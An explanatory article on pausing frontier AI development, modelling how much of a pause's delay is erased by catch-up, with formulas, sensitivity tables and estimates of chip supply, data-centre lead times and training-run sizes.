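# Catch-up after early and late pauses in AI development

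## What a pause, catch-up and an overhang are

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to some or all of the work that makes frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, more capable. A developer's main input is compute, the computing power of the specialised chips on which it trains models, runs experiments and serves users. The compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) extends this trend in a model of slowdown rules. Suppose every frontier developer stopped training new models for a year while the chip factories kept running. If developers' stocks of chips kept growing at the same pace, they would double twice during the pause. The first training run afterwards could then be about four times as large as the last one before it, and part of the delayed progress might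 arrive within a few months.

That stored-up potential is usually called an *overhang*. It is the capability gain that developers could make quickly once the rules permit it, because inputs built up while the rules held them back. *Catch-up* is progress after a pause that is faster than it would have been from the same capability level without the pause. *Residual delay* is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have without the pause. If a twelve-month pause moves a capability's arrival from January 2030 to July 2030, the residual delay is six months, and catch-up has made up the other six.

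*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, proposes measuring an overhang by the number of factors of ten by which developers could quickly scale up their training compute. The idle year above leaves an overhang of about 0.6 of a factor of ten. An overhang is released only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction, however many chips accumulate.

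### What goes into progress, and what a pause can stop

In a training run, a developer uses thousands of chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on the training data. The model's quality depends on the compute, the data and the algorithms, which are the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Research labour produces better algorithms, prepares the data and keeps the run going.

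AI agents now do some of that labour, which used to be entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the troubleshooting for which teams once held office hours, and that experiments per researcher had reached a record. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in at least once.

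Gan divides a developer's compute among capability research (training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods), safety research, and inference (running finished models for customers). So a pause need not leave chips idle. A developer that isn't allowed to train models can sell more inference, earn money from it and keep buying hardware.

A pause stops some inputs to AI development more easily than others. Inspectors can look for frontier training runs because each one uses a great many chips for a long time. Chip production is harder to stop because a rule about training does not bind chipmakers, which are mostly separate from the companies that train the models. Ideas are harder still to stop, since a researcher who may not start a large run can still think, read and test methods on small models.

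Even a strict rule leaves room for some AI progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes as a stopgap that companies use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave any remainder idle. This would end frontier training, but the group acknowledges that companies might still generate training data for later use, and that human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

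However, if a government slows AI by making compute more expensive or by slowing the spread of research ideas, developers have no stock of unused inputs to draw on when the policy ends. AI Impacts uses both cases to argue that the common claim that slowing AI creates an overhang is far too strong. It treats a cap on the size of training runs as the main case where the worry applies.

### Early and late pauses

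The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether humans or AIs are doing the research when it begins. Two milestones from the AI Futures Project help specify that starting point. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The group's test is whether companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between the two milestones is called the takeoff period.

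An early pause begins well before AI systems can do most AI research, while a late pause begins when they already do most of it or are about to. When development resumes after an early pause, developers have more chips but roughly the same number of researchers. After a late pause, they can also use the extra chips to run more AI systems as researchers.

The length of the takeoff period is a guess. The AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years in a worked example that assumes nobody slows down, but stresses that it is highly uncertain about the speed. In Gan's model, which builds on that example, compute grows eightfold over the 18 months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this growth makes research about 2.8 times as fast. By the end, better models also do research ten times as fast on the same chips. Together, these effects make research about 28 times as fast at the end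 as at the start. The entire second half of the rise on Gan's capability scale happens in the last three months.

By the same group's forecasts, a pause that began today would be late or nearly late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. They attribute enough of this speedup to AI itself to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028. These forecasts change quickly. In August, the team's median dates for the Automated Coder, the earlier and easier milestone, still ranged from 2027 to 2030.

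### The delay that remains and the speed of the restart

People arguing about overhang often confuse how much delay remains at some later date with how fast capability rises just after the restart. A pause can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In Gan's equation for capability research, progress speeds up with the square root of compute. If this research pauses for twelve months at the very start of the takeoff period while compute quadruples, and then gets its usual half of the compute, it restarts at twice its old speed. The climb to top-expert-dominating AI then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so that AI arrives roughly five months late, and catch-up has erased more than half of the pause.

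If the same pause starts at month 15, when capability is halfway up the scale, the remaining progress takes about a month and a half after the pause instead of about three months. Catch-up has little time to reduce the delay, so the final milestone comes between ten and eleven months late. This pause is much better in terms of residual delay but worse in terms of restart speed, because developers move through the upper half of the capability range at double the pace, and progress there was already fastest without a pause.

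The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on the scenario's assumptions that nothing is learned during the pause and that every chip is available on the first day after it. Both pauses are also late by the definition above. But the arithmetic does show that the same pause can both gain ten months and lead to a jump.

Residual delay also varies by capability. A capability just beyond the level at which work stopped arrives a full twelve months late, and the delay shrinks for each later capability as long as catch-up continues. How far it shrinks depends on whether developers return to the path they would have followed without the pause or only resume their old rate of progress. According to AI Impacts, the outcome lies somewhere between the two.

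### Where the objection came from

The idea of an overhang is older than the proposals to pause. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software, so there could be many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software is developed while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. In this account, chips accumulate because the software arrives late, not because of regulation.

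The possibility of an overhang can be used to argue against delay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) to arrive early and for more powerful successors to follow slowly, known as a slow takeoff. They reasoned in part that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, which would make a slow takeoff more likely.

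The best-known call for a pause came a month later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, eventually counted 31,810 signatures. The letter quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, so both sides of the later argument could cite that document. The quoted line was that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models, and the letter replied that this point had come.

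The signatories wanted a narrow pause and said explicitly that it did not cover AI development in general. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested applying it to training runs above some threshold of compute, since most researchers took a run's total computation as a good proxy for the power of the resulting model. Existing products would have stayed on the market. Chip production, smaller models and work on algorithms would also have continued, which made this an early pause of the kind that invites the overhang objection.

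Later in 2023, a group of forecasters, activists and others who already thought AI dangerous held a written debate on pausing. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes the debate and gives the standard objection. Six months without large training runs would slow algorithmic progress very slightly and would not slow hardware progress. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better hardware, and AI would improve in a single jump instead of gradually over six months. Gradual improvement seems safer because developers can find and fix faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

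The overhang argument is sound but incomplete, and it was a weaker objection to the six-month proposal than its popularity suggests. On the trend that Gan cites, training compute doubles every six months, so the pause would have covered only one doubling. Developers also need more than chips. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run would go better for a developer that had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and a pause takes away that practice.

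The objection is stronger against long pauses, and two of the debaters gave reasons why a long pause might end badly. Astral Codex Ten reports Matthew Barnett's concern that an indefinite pause would either need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it or collapse and release its overhang all at once. Nora Belrose thought that countries outside the pause would begin to catch up, and that political pressure to lift the pause quickly would then prevent a gradual exit.

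The debate also produced the argument that a pause of limited length should come late, just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to experiment on. The obvious weakness is that developers might not recognise that moment. The organisers apparently found nobody willing to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

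The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had failed to secure a halt and that its organiser, Max Tegmark, had not expected it to stop the companies. Because no pause followed, the episode provided arguments but no observations of what happens when frontier developers stop and start again.

### The return of the question in 2026

The question came up again once AI systems began doing a visible share of AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time and did not ask for an immediate stop.

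In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He still thought the 2023 letter was premature. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), this was because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, which made studying their alignment like learning human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind for two reasons, one of which was that AI had started to help build its successors across the industry.

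Slowing AI development is different from pausing it, and people now disagree about whether to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run did little to slow capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause, to last until alignment and security are much better.

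In 2023 the overhang was mostly an argument for leaving AI development alone. By 2026 people who wanted to slow development were treating it as a problem their own proposals had to address. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States paced development alone, it could gain a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. It also warns that an international agreement could leave more "dry tinder", chiefly compute that nobody is using to advance capabilities, which could contribute to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

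## How much of a pause is later erased: calendar-time and cumulative-input models

Whether a pause causes a lasting delay depends on what keeps growing while research is stopped. AI Impacts starts from two extreme cases. In the first, nothing useful grows. Developers resume where they stopped and progress at the old rate, so a twelve-month pause makes every later capability arrive twelve months late. In the second, an underlying curve determines what developers can build at each date, regardless of their earlier work. They return to that curve after the pause, and the delay disappears.

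In a calendar-time model, capability depends only on the date, so a pause causes no lasting delay. In a cumulative-input model, capability depends on the total research that people and machines have done. If they do the same amount every month, a one-year pause delays capability permanently by a year. If the amount they can do each month grows, even during the pause, they later make up part of the delay, and Gan's paper gives a formula for how much.

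### Why the truth lies between the extremes

The calendar-time extreme holds only if everything a large training run needs keeps accumulating while nobody does one. AI Impacts tests this by asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Over four years, that compounds to a factor of about 150. At that rate, a GPT-4-sized run in 2018 would have done no better than a run 150 times smaller in 2022.

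The date of a run matters a great deal, but the reason is less clear. If algorithms improve because researchers keep thinking, four years of thinking without large runs would have improved them nearly as much. But if the improvement comes from developers learning from each run how to do the next one, a pause stops it too.

AI Impacts gives weight to practice, and adds that AI progress also leads to further progress in other ways. AI tools speed up research, and products bring in revenue that pays for the next model. The promise of better models attracts investors and researchers, and chatbot users generate data for the chatbot's successor. A pause weakens all of these effects. But frightening capabilities can also turn the public or the companies themselves against further development, and a pause might delay that reaction. AI Impacts judges that the feedback favours progress on balance,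 which makes it less realistic to expect a full return to the curve AI would have followed without the pause.

A pause would cause a permanent delay if the chips that arrived during it were useless at the restart. That could happen if a training run much larger than any before it gained almost nothing from its extra size. Evidence from Whitfill and colleagues points against this. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods. For each model they estimated the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

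On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line as training compute increased about 10,000-fold. More compute produced more capability even though the methods did not change. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because the Llama models were all trained on the same amount of data regardless of size. After a long pause, developers might attempt a training run several times larger than any before it, but the comparison includes no such run.

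### Counting the research that a pause removes

Gan's equation for capability research has two factors:

speed of progress = productivity × research capacity

Productivity is how fast research goes per unit of research capacity, and it depends only on the capability of the developer's best model. Research capacity is the square root of the compute used for capability research, so it doubles every year if that compute doubles every six months.

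During a pause on capability research, the best model and productivity stay the same. Capacity keeps growing because chips keep arriving, though developers aren't allowed to use them for capability research. Each step in capability therefore takes the same total amount of research with or without a pause, but developers can do that research faster afterwards.

Let one unit of research be a month's work at the capacity available in month 0, when the takeoff period begins. Without a pause, the full 18 months supply about 31.7 units, almost half of them in the last six months. If a pause takes up months 0 to 12, developers miss the first 17.3 units and still need all 31.7. But they restart with twice the month-0 capacity, so the 31.7 units take only 11.2 months. Top-expert-dominating AI arrives in month 23.2 instead of month 18.

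The general formula does the same accounting for any pause:

C = exp(gz) × (exp(gd) − 1)

exp(gt₁) = exp(gt₀) + C

The pause begins in month z and lasts d months. Research capacity grows at a monthly rate g, which is about 0.058 if capacity doubles yearly. The pause delays a milestone from month t₀ to month t₁. By month t, capacity has grown by a factor of exp(gt). C is the increase in that factor over the pause, and it measures the research that the pause removes.

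The second line follows because the research developers complete by month t without a pause is proportional to exp(gt) − 1, the area under the curve of growing capacity. A pause subtracts C from that total. The milestone still needs the same amount of research, so developers must continue until exp(gt) exceeds its value at the original milestone date by C.

If capacity doesn't grow, the whole delay remains. For a very small g, exp(gt) is nearly 1 + gt, and the formula reduces to t₁ = t₀ + d, which is the old-rate extreme. When g is above zero, C stays the same for every later milestone while exp(gt₀) keeps growing. Adding C then makes less difference, so the delay is shorter for more distant milestones.

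The formula doesn't include productivity. Better models speed up research and so change the date t₀ at which a milestone was due, but they don't change how much later than t₀ it arrives. People who disagree about how steeply AI accelerates its own development can therefore use the same formula with different dates, but they must assume that productivity depends only on capability. That assumption would be false if researchers had useful ideas during the pause or lost skills from lack of practice.

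### Twelve months, early and late in the takeoff period

The table applies the formula to a twelve-month pause, using Gan's assumptions that capacity doubles yearly and that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan reports the residual delay of 5.2 months for a pause at the very start, and the other rows are calculated from the same formula. The last column shows how long developers spend on the capabilities they would have developed in months 15 to 18 without a pause, roughly the upper half of the capability range.

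| Pause begins | Progress left, at full speed | Time it takes after the pause | Residual delay at the end | Time spent in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | – | 0 | 3.0 months |
| Month 0 | 18 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Month 6 | 12 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 1.9 months |
| Month 12 | 6 months | 3.3 months | 9.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Month 15 | 3 months | 1.6 months | 10.6 months | 1.6 months |

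Every pause in the table lasts a year, but the residual delay doubles from the top row to the bottom. For a pause of this length, the delay depends only on how much progress remains before the milestone when the pause begins, regardless of the starting month. A milestone three months away when work stops ends up 10.6 months late, whether the takeoff period lasts 18 months or five years.

Under the formula, a one-year pause delays distant milestones very little. A milestone that is 36 months away when the pause begins arrives two months late, and one that is 60 months away arrives about half a month late. The 60-month result is the strongest support for the overhang objection, but it assumes five years of unbroken growth in research capacity, and Gan built the equation for the takeoff period, not for the years before it. The AI Futures Project also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI much sooner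 than 60 months from now, so a pause today would probably leave a delay of more than half a month.

In this model, developers who reach a capability level later because of a pause have more chips when they get there, so they progress faster. The longer the remaining delay, the more extra chips they have. Their pace at that level is the ordinary pace times exactly the factor by which capacity grows over the remaining delay. Every pause in the table doubles the pace at restart, but the advantage then shrinks. At the final milestone, developers move about 1.35 times as fast as they would have at that milestone without a pause if the pause came at month 0, and 1.84 times as fast if it came at month 15.

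But the pause accounts for the smaller part of that final acceleration. Even without a pause, the average pace in the last three months of the takeoff period is about five times that of the first 15 months. A pause at month 15 multiplies the pace of the final stretch by a further 1.9. People who worry about a final stretch of 1.6 months should be almost as worried about one of three months. Late pauses keep most of their delay, more than early ones do, but they also shorten a final stretch that was already very short.

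The final delay also doesn't show how a developer's lead changes along the way. AI Impacts notes that a leading company that pauses alone uses up its lead if progress merely resumes at the old rate, but may not if it can return to the curve. Under the formula, if a leader six months ahead pauses for twelve months while its rival carries on as before, the rival overtakes it during the pause. The leader gets back in front only at capabilities it would originally have reached more than about 15 months after it stopped.

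Gan applies a limit on delay to every milestone, not just the last. A path that falls too far behind breaks the limit even if it catches up later, because a rival could have taken over in between. By this measure, a twelve-month pause loses twelve months of lead, no matter how much catch-up follows.

### How far the answer depends on the inputs

Gan describes the six-month doubling of compute and the square-root relation between compute and research speed as illustrative, so other values are worth trying. The two assumptions enter the formula only through g. Research capacity would double every 18 months if compute doubled every nine months and the square root held, or if compute still doubled every six months but research speed responded more weakly to it.

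The next table gives the residual delay from a twelve-month pause under five assumptions. In the first two results columns, the takeoff period still lasts 18 months at full speed. All figures are calculated from the formula and adjusted in the last two rows for chips that never arrive.

| Assumption | Pause begins at month 0 | Pause begins at month 15 | Milestone 60 months off |
|---|---|---|---|
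| Chips double every 6 months | 5.2 months | 10.6 months | 0.5 months |
| Chips double every 9 months | 6.7 months | 10.9 months | 1.5 months |
| Chips double every 12 months | 7.6 months | 11.1 months | 2.4 months |
| Capacity grows at half its usual rate during the pause, then at the full rate | 8.4 months | 11.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Capacity stands still during the pause, then grows at the full rate | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

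The result for the late pause hardly changes. So little progress is left that there is little room to catch up at any growth rate, and between 10.6 and 12 months of the delay remain. The result for the pause at month 0 is much less robust. Slower chip growth alone raises the remaining delay from 5.2 to 7.6 months.

The last two rows differ in kind from the ones above them. When chips grow slowly but steadily, catch-up takes longer but eventually erases nearly all of the delay. When the pause itself holds back chip growth, part of the delay becomes permanent. If capacity grows at half its usual rate for the twelve months, developers restart with the capacity they would otherwise have had six months earlier. They never make up those six months, so a milestone 60 months off is still 6.2 months late.

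If capacity does not grow during a year-long pause, developers resume with the same chips and the same productivity, so the full year of delay remains. Gan uses this case as a benchmark for isolating the effect of time, and says that it does not hold when compute grows.

New chips can also go to uses other than capability research. A developer that spent the pause selling inference to customers may not want to take all of that compute back. If developers resumed after a pause at month 0 with a quarter of their chips on capability research, instead of the usual half, and kept that share, the residual delay would be 8.4 months instead of 5.2. With an eighth, the smaller share would cancel out the extra chips, and progress would continue at the old pace.

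The need for human labour may also slow catch-up, particularly after an early pause. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model in which research needs both compute and people. If the two count equally and the number of researchers stays fixed, research capacity grows only half as fast as it would from compute alone. In Gan's formula, this has the same effect as chips that double every twelve months, which is the third row of the table.

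The length of the takeoff period matters at least as much as the factors above. Gan cites published medians ranging from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. At Gan's growth rate, a twelve-month pause at the start of the period leaves a residual delay of about eight months if the period lasts nine months, and about two months if it lasts 36. So a pause at the Automated Coder milestone delays top-expert-dominating AI longest in worlds where AI would otherwise have moved fastest, which are also the worlds where people would most want the extra time.

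Longer pauses keep a larger share of their delay. At the start of an 18-month takeoff period, a six-month pause leaves a delay of 2.4 months, a twelve-month pause 5.2 and a 24-month pause 12.5. Longer pauses also lead to faster progress after the restart. For a five-year pause, the formula gives a residual delay of 43 months, and the entire takeoff period then takes about one month. These five-year figures are not a forecast, because they assume that companies multiply their chips a thousandfold while regulators forbid the research that would use them. They do show that a long pause would have to keep the growth in chips under control.

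### Stored chips and chips that nobody makes

In Gan's equation, capability grows faster after a restart but doesn't jump on the first day, because extra chips only speed up research. The model of Whitfill and colleagues treats the chips differently and gives a sharper restart. In this model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithmic progress accumulates from past experiments. It is faster when developers use more compute for experiments, and slower if ideas get harder to find. Training compute doesn't accumulate, because only the size of the latest run counts.

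After a pause on both training and experiments, the stored chips contribute fully as soon as developers finish a large run, but the missed experiments take time to make up. Suppose training compute quadruples each year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, so that effective compute normally grows 14-fold a year. After a twelve-month pause, the first large run gains the full factor of four in compute at once, which is worth about six months of ordinary progress. The other six months or so are a shortfall in algorithms, which then shrinks. If research speed again rises with the square root of compute, a milestone due 18 months after the pause began arrives about three months late, compared with 5.2 months under Gan's equation.

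These calculations use the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, who studied lasting slowdowns rather than pauses. They tend to overstate the speed of catch-up because the equations omit the loss of practice and any delay between getting chips and finishing an AI model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that training alone takes time. Both omissions matter most for the sudden step. The delay also matters for Gan's late pause, because a final stretch of 1.6 months leaves time for perhaps one long training run.

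The two models also suit pauses at different times. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. Their model is therefore a better guide to a pause that comes before AI systems do most of the research. Gan's equation suits a late pause better in at least one respect, because it allows for better models speeding up the development of their successors.

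When chip growth slows, the delay gets longer with each further milestone, which is the opposite of what happens after a pause. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon ends up growing half as fast too. They apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are outdated because they extend a trend measured up to 2025 and progress has been faster since, but the pattern of growing delays doesn't depend on them.

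A pause that also discouraged chipmakers would combine the two effects and could delay AI by more than the length of the pause. Suppose research capacity stood still during a 12-month pause, then doubled every 18 months instead of every 12. Using the same accounting as Gan's formula, a pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period would delay top-expert-dominating AI by almost 15 months.

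## Chips that accumulate during a pause

A rule against training frontier models doesn't cancel chip orders or halt work on half-built data centres, so companies will still receive much of the coming year's compute, which they committed to long ago. When the rule ends, though, a developer may not be able to use all of that compute, and a single training run could use even less of it.

### From order to working chip

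An AI chip starts in a factory called a fab, where machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. Another plant then packages the processor, mounting it beside stacks of fast memory. Packaging and memory, rather than the supply of processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The finished chips go into servers, which go into a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them.

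In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long most of these steps take. The first row of the table is newer and comes from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

| Step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Installing delivered chips | a few weeks to 3 months |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| Building a data centre for about a million chips | 1–3 years |
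| Adding capacity to an existing fab | about 2 years |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

A six-month pause on training would therefore barely change the supply of chips, because nearly all the chips delivered in those months would have been ordered before it began. During a twelve-month pause, most of the large data centres that opened would already have been under construction when it started. By the end of a 36-month pause, fab upgrades that began before it would have been producing chips for a year or more, but a new fab begun just before it would still be unfinished.

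Buyers can cancel chip orders, and fabs can make other kinds of chip. But owners who have started building a data centre have a strong reason to finish it, provided they can still sell inference. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

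The lead times are rough estimates and may be too long. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one that size typically takes one to two years. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but its mid-2026 schedule has the site running the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

Getting power may be the slowest step in putting existing chips to use. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency analysis of 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and calls power grids the real bottleneck. If chips are unused for lack of electricity when a pause begins, every grid connection completed during the pause adds usable compute, even if nobody makes another chip.

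### The stock of chips and its growth

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's newer chips, the TPUv7, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. If sales had stopped then, running capacity would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds as operators installed the chips they had already bought.

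Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock has grown at nearly the same pace. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, published in November, Li estimated that total compute grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, so the total a year later was about 31 million. At the same pace, it would be around 50 million by the end of 2026. These totals could easily be off by a large margin, because most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have a 90 percent range that spans a factor of two.

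Li's main result is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, much faster than raw compute. An agent's speed depends on memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second, and newer chips have improved on all three. The estimate covers only hardware, so better models would add to the growth.

In Gan's model, a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, which is too fast a rate for the world's total compute. Epoch AI's figure fits the model's slower variant, in which chips double every nine months.

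Fourfold annual growth is a better estimate for the leading companies. OpenAI's compute grew about that fast in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is also rising fourfold a year. These companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had only 15 to 20 percent of the working chips at the end of 2025.

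### Compute after 6, 12 and 36 months

If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.5 to the power *m*/12 during a pause of *m* months. That factor is 1.6 after six months, 2.5 after twelve and 15.6 after 36.

Calculating slower growth in the chip stock requires an estimate of how much of the stock is new. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter's sales make up 1 − 1/2.5^(1/4), or about 20 percent, of it. Epoch AI's totals for late 2025 are similar, with about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter. If new orders stopped and six months of existing orders arrived at the present rate, they would add two quarters' sales, or 41 percent of the current stock.

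Flat spending would produce more than that, because AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Each quarter's sales would then provide nearly 7 percent more computing power than the last.

| What happens to chip supply | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.6× | 2.5× | 15.6× |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 1.5× | 2.0× | 4.9× |
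| New orders stop and six months of existing orders arrive | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year | 2.1× | 4.6× | 97× |

For a six-month pause, the first three rows give nearly the same figure, because the chips that would arrive in that time are already on their way when the pause begins. For a 36-month pause, the largest of the three figures is eleven times the smallest. Even in the top row, 60 percent of the final stock arrives in the last year of the pause, mostly from orders that buyers would place after the pause began. Whether they would keep ordering depends on how much they could earn without better models.

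Three more years of growth at the past year's rate would produce the 97-fold figure, but this is not a forecast. Much of the recent gain came from a new generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

### Old chips, scarce power and busy chips

Chip ageing hardly matters while the stock grows quickly. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, only about 6 percent of the world's AI compute is in chips sold more than three years ago. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. It thinks AI hardware generally lasts several years, but notes that people dispute the exact lifespan.

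Ageing matters much more if production falls during a long pause. Suppose every chip lasts four years. By the end of a 36-month pause, operators would have lost all the chips that were more than a year old at the start, or 40 percent of the original stock. This would reduce the final multiple only from 15.6 to 15.2 with continued growth, from 4.9 to 4.5 with flat spending, and from 1.4 to 1.0 if new orders stopped. A three-year pause that ended chip orders would therefore leave developers with about as much compute as they had at the start.

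Operators may retire chips before they fail, because older chips need more power for each operation. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power for about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million two years later, so each gigawatt ran almost 80 percent more compute. A company with spare power can keep its old chips running alongside new ones, but a company without it can get more compute by unplugging working chips to free power for new ones.

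Chips that served customers during a pause are also in use when it ends. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought a shortage of compute was probably near, especially for AI agents, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. At the restart, a developer would have to take chips away from paying customers, rent more at a high price, or begin with whatever it had spare. Contracts may also make it slower to get more chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as mostly renting its compute on long-term contracts, which secure the chips it already has but also tie up chips that a rival might want.

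In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals might let a developer with enough money pool chips faster than ownership figures suggest. But they only move chips between developers, so they can raise one company's multiple above those in the table without raising the world's.

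### A larger fleet and a larger training run

The table of multiples describes the whole fleet, whose size matters most for work that operators can divide into separate jobs. Small groups of chips at any site can answer customers, run AI agents or carry out modest experiments. In a large training run, however, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results at every step, so slow links leave chips idle. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), training runs have grown mainly by using larger single systems, which by then contained more than 100,000 chips. A developer can spread a run over several sites, but must then work around slower connections.

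The size of the largest site is therefore a better guide to the next large training run than the size of the fleet. The largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, but it grows in steps. In Epoch AI's schedule, xAI's Colossus 2 reaches 1.1 million in July 2026, and no other site is due to pass it until October 2027, when one reaches 2 million. Another is due to reach 3.5 million that November.

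If a pause on frontier training began now and lasted six months, the fleet would grow by more than half while the largest site stayed the same size. If it lasted twelve months, the largest site would roughly triple in size, growing proportionally more than the fleet. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, stored chips raise capability as soon as a developer finishes a larger run, so capability would jump by quite different amounts after these two pauses. Construction dates slip, so a gap in the schedule is a poor reason to choose a particular length of pause.

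Even before a pause, the largest training run is much smaller than the chip fleet would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers use about 30 percent of that in training, so one H100-equivalent would contribute about 2.3×10²¹ operations over 90 days.

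| Chips used for 90 days | H100-equivalents | Total operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in July 2026 | 1.1 million | 2.6×10²⁷ | 5 |
| All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 4.0×10²⁷ | 8 |
| Hyperion in January 2028, as planned | 3.7 million | 8.6×10²⁷ | 17 |
| All chips sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 7.2×10²⁸ | 145 |

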